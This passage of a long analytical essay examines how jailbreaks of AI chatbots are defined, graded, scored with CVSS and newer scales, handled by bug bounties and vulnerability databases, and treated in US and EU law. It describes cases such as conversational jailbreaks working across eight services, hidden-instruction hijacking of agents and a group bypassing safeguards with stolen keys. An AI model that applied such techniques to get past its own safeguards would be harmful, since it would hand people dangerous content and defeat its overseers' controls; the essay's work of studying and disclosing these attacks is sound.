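The trials compare a model with the internet, but an owner deciding how much to spend on safeguards also has to consider the other models an attacker could use. If a rival's chatbot or a downloaded model gives the same answer, blocking it in one model may protect almost nobody. Anthropic relied on this comparison with other models when it objected to the withdrawal of Fable 5.

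Moore and Anderson describe a model by the economist Hal Varian that fits part of this problem. It borrows a story about an island where each family builds its own stretch of the flood wall, so everyone's safety depends on the laziest family. Varian found that this kind of defence becomes less reliable as more people take part. Similarly, a person looking for weapons instructions can try one chatbot after another and needs only one to comply.

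In the invented example, suppose that four out of five attackers who fail with this developer's chatbot succeed with an equally capable rival. Only $20 million of the third parties' $100 million expected loss then depends on what this developer does, and the spending that would be best for everyone falls from $6 million to $4 million. Every other developer can make the same calculation and cut back too, which leaves third parties with most of the loss. Third parties would gain far more from a rule that bound all the developers, though even that wouldn't affect models people have already downloaded.

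## Whose policy is violated, and who decides that it was

Each company writes its own rules about what its chatbots shouldn't produce and changes them when it sees fit. A rule binding all developers would first need some agreement on what to forbid.

People disagree much less about what counts as spam, and the mailbox owner can settle a doubtful case by marking the message as spam or moving it back to the inbox. But in a jailbreak, the person who receives weapons instructions wanted them and won't report a mistake, and the target of abusive text never sees the conversation. Someone else has to decide whether the output broke a rule, usually the company that wrote the rule or an outside researcher interpreting it.

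### How far company rules differ

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares 16 policies from nine developers with eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. The researchers went through every line by hand and found 314 separate risks, which they grouped into 45 categories. They then grouped the 45 categories into 16 broader ones, and those into four. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) uses the whole hierarchy to test models. Only four of the 45 categories appeared in every company's policies: harassment, violations of privacy, sensitive kinds of personal data, and a general heading for other crimes.

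The abusive-text case therefore probably breaks a rule at all nine companies. But the researchers divided harassment into 11 kinds of behaviour, including threats, insults, trolling and cursing, and no company named more than six of them. Only the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, had rules about offensive language in general. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, specifically banned nude images of people who hadn't consented.

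These counts cover only written rules, and companies may forbid more than they write down. Baidu's user agreement didn't mention child sexual abuse material, but that doesn't mean Baidu allows it. Mistral relied on a broad ban on illegal content where other companies gave long lists. Still, an outsider can't easily show that an answer violated an unwritten rule.

Companies can't simply rely on the law either. The paper counts seven categories shared by the three jurisdictions, though it lists ten, and harassment isn't one of them. The EU's AI Act attached mandatory requirements to only seven categories. Together, the companies' policies named more categories than the regulations of any of the three jurisdictions, including China. DeepSeek and Baidu did follow the Chinese rules on generative AI closely, each covering more than 90 per cent of the categories in those rules.

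More recent comparisons find a similar mixture. According to *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), every provider it examined except xAI explicitly prohibits bullying, humiliating or shaming people, but only Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google have specific terms on sexually explicit content. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares the rules for five families of downloadable models. All five restrict harm, lawbreaking and deception. DeepSeek also restricts military use, and the licence for Stable Diffusion restricts some medical and legal uses. The usage policy for Alibaba's Qwen models doesn't appear in the model cards, the documents that describe each model, so someone could download Qwen and break a policy they had never seen.

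Company rules can also forbid innocent content. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) reproduces a content policy for OpenAI's image generator DALL·E that ruled out anything not "G-rated", the American film rating for all ages. The policy also ruled out images of politicians, protests and people with health problems, so a picture of a nurse beside a patient's bed would apparently have violated it.

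### The same output before and after a rewrite

OpenAI replaced its usage policies on 10 January 2024, the same month NIST made abuse a fourth attacker goal. According to *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, the new version dropped the separate prohibitions on military uses and on depicting violence. It also became the only policy in the comparison to cover discouraging people from taking part in elections.

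Suppose a user had ChatGPT draft a training timetable for an army unit. On 9 January, this arguably violated a named prohibition. Two days later, the model could have been exactly the same, but that prohibition no longer existed. A more general rule could still have covered some military work. By contrast, a text that misled people about whether they were entitled to vote violated a named prohibition only on the later date.

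If a company rewrites its policy to allow something but hasn't yet retrained its model, the model may keep refusing. Getting round that technical restriction still counts as misuse enablement under the 2025 edition's definition, even though the owner no longer objects to the output.

Such gaps are probably common. OpenAI says that training may lag behind changes to its Model Spec, and that it usually writes the Spec for a point up to three months ahead.

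### Is "intended behaviour" definite enough to violate?

Treating jailbreaks as attacks on integrity requires a specification S of permitted outputs, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) is one of the most detailed public attempts to provide one. It outlines the models' "intended behavior", and one of the three goals it gives for that behaviour is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. The rules therefore serve the company as well as the public, which is easy to forget when a tester reports a "safety violation".

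OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. In OpenAI's examples, a hard rule forbids helping with a bomb. A request to be "roasted", or insulted for fun, should usually take priority over the policy against abuse, which has less authority. This matters for defining a jailbreak, because a user who overrides a default has done something the model's owner allows.

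OpenAI had said that an earlier version of its Model Spec covered every reason it intended its models to refuse. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), says that care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms.

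It is much easier to show that a chatbot broke a rule against bomb instructions than to show that it failed to act with care. OpenAI made a similar point in March, arguing that if the only rule were to be "helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate which content a model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions.

The new Spec, however, is much less vague than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines and essentially the same order of authority. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, also reports that firm limits remain where OpenAI thinks people need protection, while most other rules are defaults. So the weapons case is still a clear violation.

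Abusive text is less clear. A user can consent to insults aimed at himself but not to insults aimed at his neighbour. If no hard rule covers the insults, the decision depends on harm and care, and two careful readers of the Spec might well disagree about a mildly cruel limerick. The Spec's examples may not help much. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

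The updated Spec also has an extended discussion of following the spirit of instructions as well as their letter. A user who finds a gap in the wording can therefore no longer claim that the output was permitted. But this makes the boundary less definite, because someone has to decide what the spirit of a rule requires.

Outside standards don't yet define "intended behaviour" where company policies leave it unclear. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers have had little independent guidance on writing model specs, and they list eight open problems. For now, intended behaviour seems definite enough to violate where a company has set a firm limit, but often not elsewhere.

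### How testers decide that a jailbreak worked

Researchers usually test a model's restrictions with a list of forbidden requests. They put each request to the model, often with a jailbreak added, and a grader decides whether the answer counts as a success. The grader may be a person, a program that looks for phrases typical of refusals, or another language model. If the grader gives marks, the researchers also have to choose a pass mark. They then report the attack success rate,

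(1/n) Σ J(Rᵢ, Pᵢ),

where n is the number of requests, Pᵢ is one of them, Rᵢ is the model's answer, and J is 1 if the grader counts the answer as a success and 0 otherwise.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish s, the verdict researchers would ideally have, from J, the verdict they use in its place. When a company's policy sets the standard, s is an expert's decision on whether the answer violates that policy. Researchers use J because they rarely have an expert to judge thousands of answers.

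Errors can enter before grading, when a list of forbidden requests includes some that the policy doesn't clearly forbid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that an earlier study had written to violate large companies' usage policies. That study reported success rates above 80 per cent for political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. But Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten political requests would clearly violate the policy if the model complied. Seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. Under "adult content", one supposedly forbidden request asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

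Testers also decide how many tries an attacker gets. Another study reported that its own method succeeded on 89 per cent of requests and a rival method on 31 per cent. However, it had selected the best of 392 answers for its own method and taken a single answer for the rival. If a request succeeds once in a hundred tries on average, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

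Chouldechova and colleagues then tried each plain request 50 times, without a jailbreak, on a Llama 2 model set to choose its words very randomly. At least one try succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. The best jailbreak in a published comparison scored 88 per cent on the same model, though with a slightly different grader. It is hard to say whether a person who asks the same plain question 50 times has circumvented anything.

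### Two graders and the same 100 answers

Suppose testers put the same 100 requests for forbidden instructions to two chatbots, A and B. One grader counts any answer that isn't a refusal, while the other counts only forbidden content that would be useful to the person asking.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 60 | 75 |
| Jokes, generalities and other harmless replies | 18 | 3 |
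| Forbidden instructions that wouldn't work | 10 | 2 |
| Forbidden instructions that would work | 12 | 20 |
| Success rate, counting any non-refusal | 40% | 25% |
| Success rate, counting only useful forbidden content | 12% | 20% |

For the same 100 answers from chatbot A, one grader gives a success rate of 40 per cent and the other gives 12 per cent. They also disagree about which chatbot is safer. Another grader, who asked only whether the answer contained forbidden instructions, would find 22 successes for each chatbot and rate them equally safe.

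None of the three has made a mistake. The first measures how often the model refuses. The second comes closer to measuring danger, so a tester who is worried about people outside the system should prefer it. The third is probably nearest to the company's policy, since a ban on weapons instructions presumably covers bad instructions too. A tester who wants to know whether a policy was violated should prefer the third.

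In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated graders the same 1,040 answers from two older Llama models. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the grader and the model.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human reader | 4.2% | 5.0% |

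The HarmBench classifier, which checks for clear examples of the requested behaviour, made Llama 3 look safer, although the difference could be due to chance. It missed many answers to requests for fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama 3 look less safe, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The human reader found little difference between the models.

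The pass mark also affected the success rate. With one grader that scored answers from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6 per cent when 3 or higher counted as success and 1.3 per cent when only a 5 did.

The human reader, who was one of the researchers, counted steps for making weapons or hacking even if they wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. That seems sensible, but another reader might have chosen differently and reached different verdicts. Wan and colleagues also point out that a reader who can check a piece of code may be unable to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false.

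Few researchers explain such choices. Of the 76 papers on testing that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the grader. A published success rate may therefore reflect neither the model developer's policy nor any standard the researchers chose for themselves.

Some evidence on grader agreement is more reassuring. In *ADVERSA* (2026), three graders agreed on all four clear successes, and their disagreements were mostly about whether a refusal was flat or softer. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares a grader that looks for keywords with a stricter one based on a language model. The two graders gave different success rates but ranked 79 models in much the same order (correlation 0.87). But *ShallowDefend*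 (2026) finds only moderate correlations between graders' verdicts on individual answers, and warns against treating any one grader's success rate as the truth.

Graders agree most easily about failures. The eight graders that Wan and colleagues tested were unanimous on 928 of the 1,040 answers, and they marked 918 of those as failures. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the human reader counted as successes. A large difference between two models will probably remain if the grader changes, but a difference of a few percentage points may not.

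### When a successful jailbreak produces nonsense

A jailbroken answer may be wrong or useless. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research in which common graders counted invented answers as successes. They suggest that jailbreaks made of meaningless strings of characters may cause the model to invent more answers, and so appear more effective than they are. In one study, the grader accepted answers that contained only the special markers a model uses for unknown words or the end of a text.

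This can bias a comparison even if the grader is equally accurate overall for both models. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the grader accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The success rate it reports will on average be

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Suppose both models have a true rate of 0.5 and the grader correctly judges 80 per cent of each model's answers. If its TPR is 0.9 and its FPR is 0.3 on the first model, the reported rate is 0.60. If they are 0.76 and 0.16 on the second, the reported rate is 0.46. The second model then looks considerably safer, although the two are equally easy to jailbreak.

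### The political objection

Grading can at best show that an output broke a rule, not whether anyone should want the rule enforced. Some critics think the language of security hides the second question.

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) made this criticism in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, before ChatGPT existed. They quote the US defence research agency DARPA, which aimed to make machine learning "safe and incapable of being deceived", and ask from whom it should be safe and who would be deceiving it. Their main example is face recognition, which can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. A photographer may alter pictures of a demonstration so that software can't identify the people in them. Someone may probe a model to find out whether a company trained it on their face, which could help them sue.

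Researchers in the field would call all of these people attackers, and a defence that stops malicious attackers would stop them too. Albert and colleagues also worry that an arms race could make surveillance worse. If protesters learn to defeat face recognition, a government may start identifying people by the way they walk.

Their argument concerns people a system watches, while a jailbreaker is usually a customer. But the objection applies at least as strongly to content rules, which limit what people can get a machine to write. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* describes the pressure on Chinese companies to prevent content "subverting state power" or "undermining national unity" as censorship. Suppose a student gets a Chinese chatbot to discuss a forbidden political subject by disguising the question. Under NIST's content-neutral definition, the student has enabled misuse just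 as the person in the weapons case did. A tester could put both requests on one list of forbidden requests, and each success would count equally toward the success rate.

Security specialists can reply that owners have always set the policy. Shirey defined an attack partly as a violation of the system's own security policy, and Biba accepted that a system with integrity might follow a bad code of behavior. An employee who leaks evidence of fraud has breached her employer's confidentiality, but calling it a breach doesn't imply that she did wrong. On this view, "misuse" means only that somebody got around the owner's restriction.

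The reply works for the definition but doesn't address how people use the results. "Misuse" suggests wrongdoing more strongly than "loss of confidentiality" does, and an attack's success rate doesn't measure whether the rule deserved to be followed. A company may decline to write something, as a printer may turn down a job, and the customer can go elsewhere. That defense is much weaker when a government imposes the same restriction on every company in the country.

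Albert and colleagues ask people who secure a machine learning product to find out how its owner will use it, and ask sellers not to strengthen systems against protesters whose rights are at risk. They don't want researchers to stop defending these systems, and they admit that voluntary promises have done little to restrain the spyware industry. For jailbreaks, an easier first step would be to name the rule that was broken. A report could say "twenty-two answers violated this company's policy of 10 January 2024" instead of "the model is 22 per cent unsafe", which implies that everyone shares the company's standard. Others could then check the claim and dispute the standard.

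## How jailbreaks are reported, scored and treated in law

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their main bug bounties, the programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. They want people to report jailbreaks by other routes, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered substantial rewards for a few kinds.

### Why the main bounties exclude jailbreaks

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty with Bugcrowd in April 2023, offering $200 to $20,000 per flaw. The program excluded model safety issues because, Bugcrowd said, they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). It made an exception for content problems that also had a verifiable security impact on a service the bounty covered (TechTarget).

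A programmer can fix a faulty line of code and check that the fault is gone, but a model trained to refuse one jailbreak may still be vulnerable to hundreds of similar ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites research by one of its authors, who combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A company that paid for each of them would spend a lot and might not be much safer.

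But the argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. In June 2026, Anthropic trained its filter against the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5 in less than three weeks, which is fairly close to patching a bug, though Anthropic says software flaws are still easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. The argument would also apply equally to hidden instructions, because nobody can directly fix the weakness behind them either, yet companies pay for reports of them.

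Google gives a more practical reason. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) directs people with concerns about content to the in-product feedback button because it records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need for retraining. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as doubting that a reward programme is "the right format" for such issues. A bounty form could presumably ask for the model version too, so the need for this information explains the use of the feedback button better than it explains the absence of a reward.

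Before October 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded jailbreaks that produce forbidden or false content "in your own session", but accepted hidden instructions that change a victim's account without the victim noticing. The distinction was whether the attack reached another user. The current programme keeps roughly the same distinction and pays up to $20,000 for attacks that modify a victim's account or data in Google's main products.

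Those older rules also covered inputs that reliably make a security control misclassify something, if an attacker could exploit the error. A jailbreak that gets past a safety filter fits this description if the filter counts as a security control. Google excluded jailbreaks by name, so it did not have to decide whether the filter counts.

OpenAI (2026) came closer to creating a reporting channel for misuse when it launched a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. The programme accepts reports of abuse and safety risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". It covers hidden instructions that hijack a victim's AI agent, as long as the attack works at least half the time, and SecurityWeek puts the top reward at $7,500. Jailbreaks are still out of scope. OpenAI gives the examples of a model that uses rude language or returns information anyone could find with a search engine.

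OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that offer a direct path to "user harm" and have a discrete remedy. The phrase "user harm" fits someone whose assistant has been hijacked, but it fits the abusive-text case poorly because the person who receives the abuse may never have used ChatGPT.

### Private programmes for the worst cases

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks that work broadly and elicit sufficiently dangerous knowledge. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons, and gave invited researchers access to unreleased safeguards. A later Anthropic programme raised the limit to $25,000. OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for biological risks into a permanent private one in July and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Participants must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure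 agreement.

Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that exceptional critical findings in OpenAI's ordinary bug bounty can now earn more than three times as much. We can't infer from the prices which flaw does more harm, since a bounty also has to compete with what criminals would pay. But $50,000 is a large sum for a kind of flaw that the company's public programmes exclude.

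The rules Anthropic published on 7 May 2026 for its main bounty excluded jailbreaks, harmful content and invented answers because that programme covers "our infrastructure and code". Researchers could report them to a separate email address. After the export controls in June, Anthropic opened another programme for jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities, on the same reporting platform as its security bounty. It also said it was forming a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

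A person who reports the hidden-instruction case to Google or OpenAI has a reasonable chance of a reward. To qualify for one, a person reporting the weapons case needs a technique that works on many questions and an invitation to the right programme. A person reporting abusive text mostly has just the feedback button. The companies seem to sort reports by how bad the consequences are and whether another user is the victim, which they can do without deciding whether a jailbreak violates integrity.

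### Two jailbreaks in a vulnerability database

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long helped people who find software flaws contact the companies responsible. In 2025 it handled jailbreaks the same way. It published a note in January, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, and a broader one in April, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*.

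The April note, VU#667211, describes two conversational jailbreaks that two people had reported. One worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other worked on seven of those eight. Almost identical wording worked on all of them, which the centre took as evidence of an industry-wide weakness. It called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought serious misuse was more likely because they worked on so many services. It said they could elicit content about weapons, drugs, phishing and malicious code, among other subjects.

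Most of the companies had about seven weeks' notice before publication. According to the note's summary, "various affected vendors" provided statements and fixes, but its vendor list includes only one statement, from DeepSeek, and shows that six other vendors sent none.

DeepSeek's reply applies the old categories. The reporter had apparently got the model to reveal its system prompt and internal settings. DeepSeek concluded that the model had made these up, so no information had leaked and this was a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The centre's list therefore marks DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first technique, although the text of the same note names it among the affected services. DeepSeek was right if a vulnerability has to involve a leak, but if getting round a safeguard is enough, the technique worked and the centre was right to list it.

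In their March 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed avoiding this argument by having outsiders report "flaws" in general-purpose AI, a term that covers security holes, harmful content and biased answers. They wanted a standard report form, disclosure programmes that accept all such flaws and protect people who report in good faith, and a body to pass reports on to every developer whose models share the flaw. The April note shows why such a body matters, since one report to one company would have left seven services exposed.

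Using a single term for all forbidden content makes a report easier to submit but harder to act on, because the recipient still has to separate urgent cases, such as a planned bioweapon, from minor ones, such as a rude poem.

### Scoring a jailbreak with CVSS

For software, companies usually set priorities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. The base score in version 3.1 combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage it does, and it measures damage only as loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). Each loss is rated none, low or high, which count as 0, 0.22 and 0.56. The three ratings give

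ISS = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A),

and the impact is 6.42 × ISS.

Take an attack that anyone can carry out over a network, with no special difficulty, no privileges and no help from a victim, and whose effects stay within the attacked system. In CVSS notation this is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U. Its exploitability is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89.

The score is the sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. But if the impact is zero, the score is 0.0 no matter how easy the attack is.

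Suppose the scorer judges that a jailbreak damages integrity badly and the other two properties slightly. Then ISS = 1 − 0.78 × 0.44 × 0.78 ≈ 0.732, the impact is about 4.70, and the sum of 8.59 rounds up to 8.6. The other readings of a jailbreak give quite different scores for the same attack.

| How the scorer reads the jailbreak | C | I | A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, with no loss under the triad | None | None | None | 0.0 |
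| Slight loss of integrity | None | Low | None | 5.3 |
| Serious loss of integrity | None | High | None | 7.5 |
| Serious disclosure | High | None | None | 7.5 |
| Serious loss of integrity, slight loss of the others | Low | High | Low | 8.6 |

CVSS labels a score of 0.0 "none", 4.0 to 6.9 "medium" and 7.0 to 8.9 "high". A security team that fixes everything above 7 would treat the jailbreak as urgent or ignore it, depending on how the scorer defines the terms. Other scoring choices matter less. For example, counting the user's ordinary account as a privilege lowers the score from 8.6 to 7.6.

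The table also has no score between zero and 5.3 for an attack this easy, because even the smallest possible impact scores 5.3. The CERT Coordination Center thought its jailbreaks were of low severity, but CVSS can't rate them that way.

None of these scores depends on what the user obtained. A scorer who considered only the broken restriction would rate weapons instructions and a sonnet from a financial assistant as the same serious loss of integrity. To rate the sonnet as low impact, the scorer would have to consider consequences that the three properties don't describe.

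Version 4.0, published in 2023, partly counts harm to outsiders. It rates confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems the attack affects. If a hijacked assistant deleted files on a company's server, the damage would count in the second set of ratings. It also has a "safety" value for cases where an attack could foreseeably injure people, as with a medical pump or a factory robot. An organisation can use this value to adjust the score for its own circumstances, but the supplier's optional safety rating doesn't change the score.

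That improves on version 3.1, but it still requires a system failure that hurts somebody. In the weapons case, the chatbot only gives a person information, which the person may or may not use to build something months later. One scorer could stretch the safety value to cover this, but another could reasonably decline to.

### Fifty-six attacks scored by three language models

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* tests whether the usual scoring systems can tell attacks on language models apart. Its two researchers collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types. Two types were jailbreaks, one with access to the model's internals and one without. The others were prompt injection, evasion, poisoning, copying a model, and working out whether particular data had been used to train it.

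The researchers applied four scoring systems: CVSS, Microsoft's older DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating, and SSVC, which sorts flaws by how urgently someone should act. Scoring 56 attacks under all four systems by hand would have taken experts months, so the researchers had GPT-4o, a Llama 3.2 model and Perplexity AI rate every factor. They then averaged the three ratings and reviewed the models' reasoning themselves.

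For the numerical systems, they measured how much each factor differed between attacks with the coefficient of variation,

CV = standard deviation / mean.

For CVSS and SSVC, whose factors take named values, the study used entropy to measure how much each factor's values varied across the attacks. Entropy is zero if every attack gets the same value and one bit if half get one value and half another. Scores varied little across the attacks. Factors with a fixed set of technical values, as in CVSS, were the worst at distinguishing the attacks, and more general factors did better.

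This result is unsurprising. Nearly every attack on a hosted chatbot arrives over the network, for example, so a factor based on that can't distinguish one attack from another. The result also fits the arithmetic above, because a system that doesn't score harm outside the machine can't rank jailbreaks by it.

But the method could have produced some of this uniformity. Averaging pulls scores towards the middle. If three models rate one attack 2, 5 and 8 and another 4, 5 and 6, both average 5, which hides the models' wider disagreement about the first. Language models may also tend to give middling ratings when a description is vague. Experts would need to score at least a sample of the same attacks to separate these explanations.

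The researchers checked their method against nine software flaws that people had already scored. On CVSS, the models matched seven of the nine exactly and missed one factor in each of the other two. One of those errors raised the score from 7.2 to 9.8, because the models rated the flaw as requiring no privileges where the official entry required high ones. On SSVC, only one of the nine matched on every factor. The researchers attributed the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments. Such changes may explain why a flaw is no longer under active attack, but not why the models often rated the technical damage as partial where people had rated it total.

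All nine flaws date from 2014 to 2019, so the official scores may have been in the models' training data. They are also all ordinary software flaws, so good agreement on them shows only that the models can apply CVSS where people already know how to apply it. People dispute whether a jailbreak is a loss of integrity at all, and averaging three models' scores gives a consistent answer but no reason to think it is correct.

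### Scales made for jailbreaks

Companies have begun to build their own scales. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, scores the hundreds of reports it receives each month with a system it describes as "CVSS-like". 0DIN says a recent extension added seven attributes for categories of harm that the system had lacked. The system therefore starts from the content of the model's answer, which CVSS leaves out.

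In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. Its levels run from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. The level comes from adding scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
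- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find the technique

If the first score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets the minimum level, and assessors can assign a higher one if, for example, nobody can fix the weakness soon.

The scale measures what the attacker gains, much like the estimates of uplift in trials with novices, and uses this as a stand-in for harm to other people. It doesn't mention confidentiality, integrity or availability. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that found it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been dangerous. The same behaviour today scores zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

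This is more sensible than giving both an 8.6, but it has odd consequences. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets the lowest mark for discoverability, so publishing it raises the severity rating of the same jailbreak. And the comparison with existing tools includes other companies' models, so a weakness that every chatbot shares could score near zero for each of them.

Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the first criterion. The company had found that weaker models could do the same as the Amazon researchers' technique, so the criterion would presumably rate that technique CJS-0 or close to it. Anthropic was working on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it invited criticism, which should limit self-serving definitions. But a government that cares about the spread of hacking skills might weigh the criteria differently.

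The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it doesn't help with the abusive-text case. Even an extended version would probably give insults a zero, because anybody can write them without a chatbot. That zero would mean that the model adds little, whereas a zero from CVSS can mean that the harm falls outside its categories. A reader who sees only the number can't tell which is meant.

Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, proposed a similar rating system in November. It grades jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. If the large developers adopt it, they will in practice be scoring misuse separately from other security flaws, however the taxonomies classify it.

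### Permission to test

People who look for flaws in someone else's system risk being sued, so bounty rules often include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against research done in good faith. Anthropic's rules of May 2026 contain one for people who research and disclose vulnerabilities "in accordance with this Policy". The same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope but asks people to report them by email, so a cautious researcher couldn't be sure that the promise covered jailbreak research. Anthropic also reserves the right to decide whether research was done in good faith.

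American copyright law draws a similar line between research on security flaws and research on harmful outputs. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice, and one already protects good-faith research into security flaws. In 2024, researchers asked for another to cover work on bias, harmful outputs and similar faults in generative AI.

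The Copyright Office advised against the exemption from section 1201 that October, on fairly narrow grounds, and the Librarian agreed. The Office found that the researchers' troubles, such as suspended accounts, came from companies' control of their own platforms, and an exemption wouldn't restore those accounts.

Researchers who study security flaws therefore have an express exemption that those who study harmful content lack. Jailbreak research could fall into either category. A researcher who accepts the integrity reading can argue that a bypassed refusal is a security flaw and that the existing exemption applies. Even then, if the software runs on someone else's computers, the exemption requires the operator's authorisation, so the researcher still depends on the wording of the safe harbour. It is also doubtful that typing an unusual question bypasses a control on access to a copyrighted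 work in the first place.

### Stolen keys and valid accounts

Microsoft went to court over forbidden content in December 2024, when it sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in federal court in Virginia. It named four of the defendants the following February. Microsoft alleged that the group had collected customers' stolen access keys, used them to reach its hosted OpenAI models, bypassed the safeguards and sold the access to others. The buyers made sexual images of celebrities and other people without their consent.

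Microsoft's claims mostly concerned its own systems, although the people in those images were the obvious victims. It alleged racketeering and breaches of section 1201 and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The claims relied heavily on the stolen keys, because using another customer's key is unauthorised access on any interpretation.

A jailbreaker who logs in with their own password would be much harder to sue under the hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer hadn't exceeded his authorised access when he searched a licence plate database for money. He was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. The law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not everyone who uses an open part for a bad reason.

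The weapons case seems closer to the police officer's case than to the one involving stolen keys. A company could argue that its refusals put part of the model off limits, and the Court left open whether such limits must be technical or can also come from contracts and policies. But a refusal that a user can get past by rewording the question is a weak barrier. The company could more easily claim breach of its terms of service, which lets it close the account but does little for anyone the user has harmed.

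### Cybersecurity in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. They must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The attacks it lists include poisoned training data, attacks on confidentiality, and inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake".

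The hidden-instruction case fits this wording well because an outsider changes what the assistant does. The weapons case fits only if an accurate answer can be a mistake, which a supporter of the integrity reading would accept, and if a paying user can be an unauthorised third party, which is harder to accept.

The question may seldom arise, because Article 15 applies to systems in areas such as hiring, policing and medical devices, and a general chatbot isn't usually one of them. Article 55 is more relevant to the weapons case. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and reduce systemic risks and, as a separate duty, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model. The EU can therefore require a developer to work on jailbreaks that lead to weapons without first deciding that they are security breaches. Insults aimed at one private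 person are unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

### Jailbreaks and export controls

The US Commerce Department's order of June 2026 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treated a jailbreak more severely than any of these rules did. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

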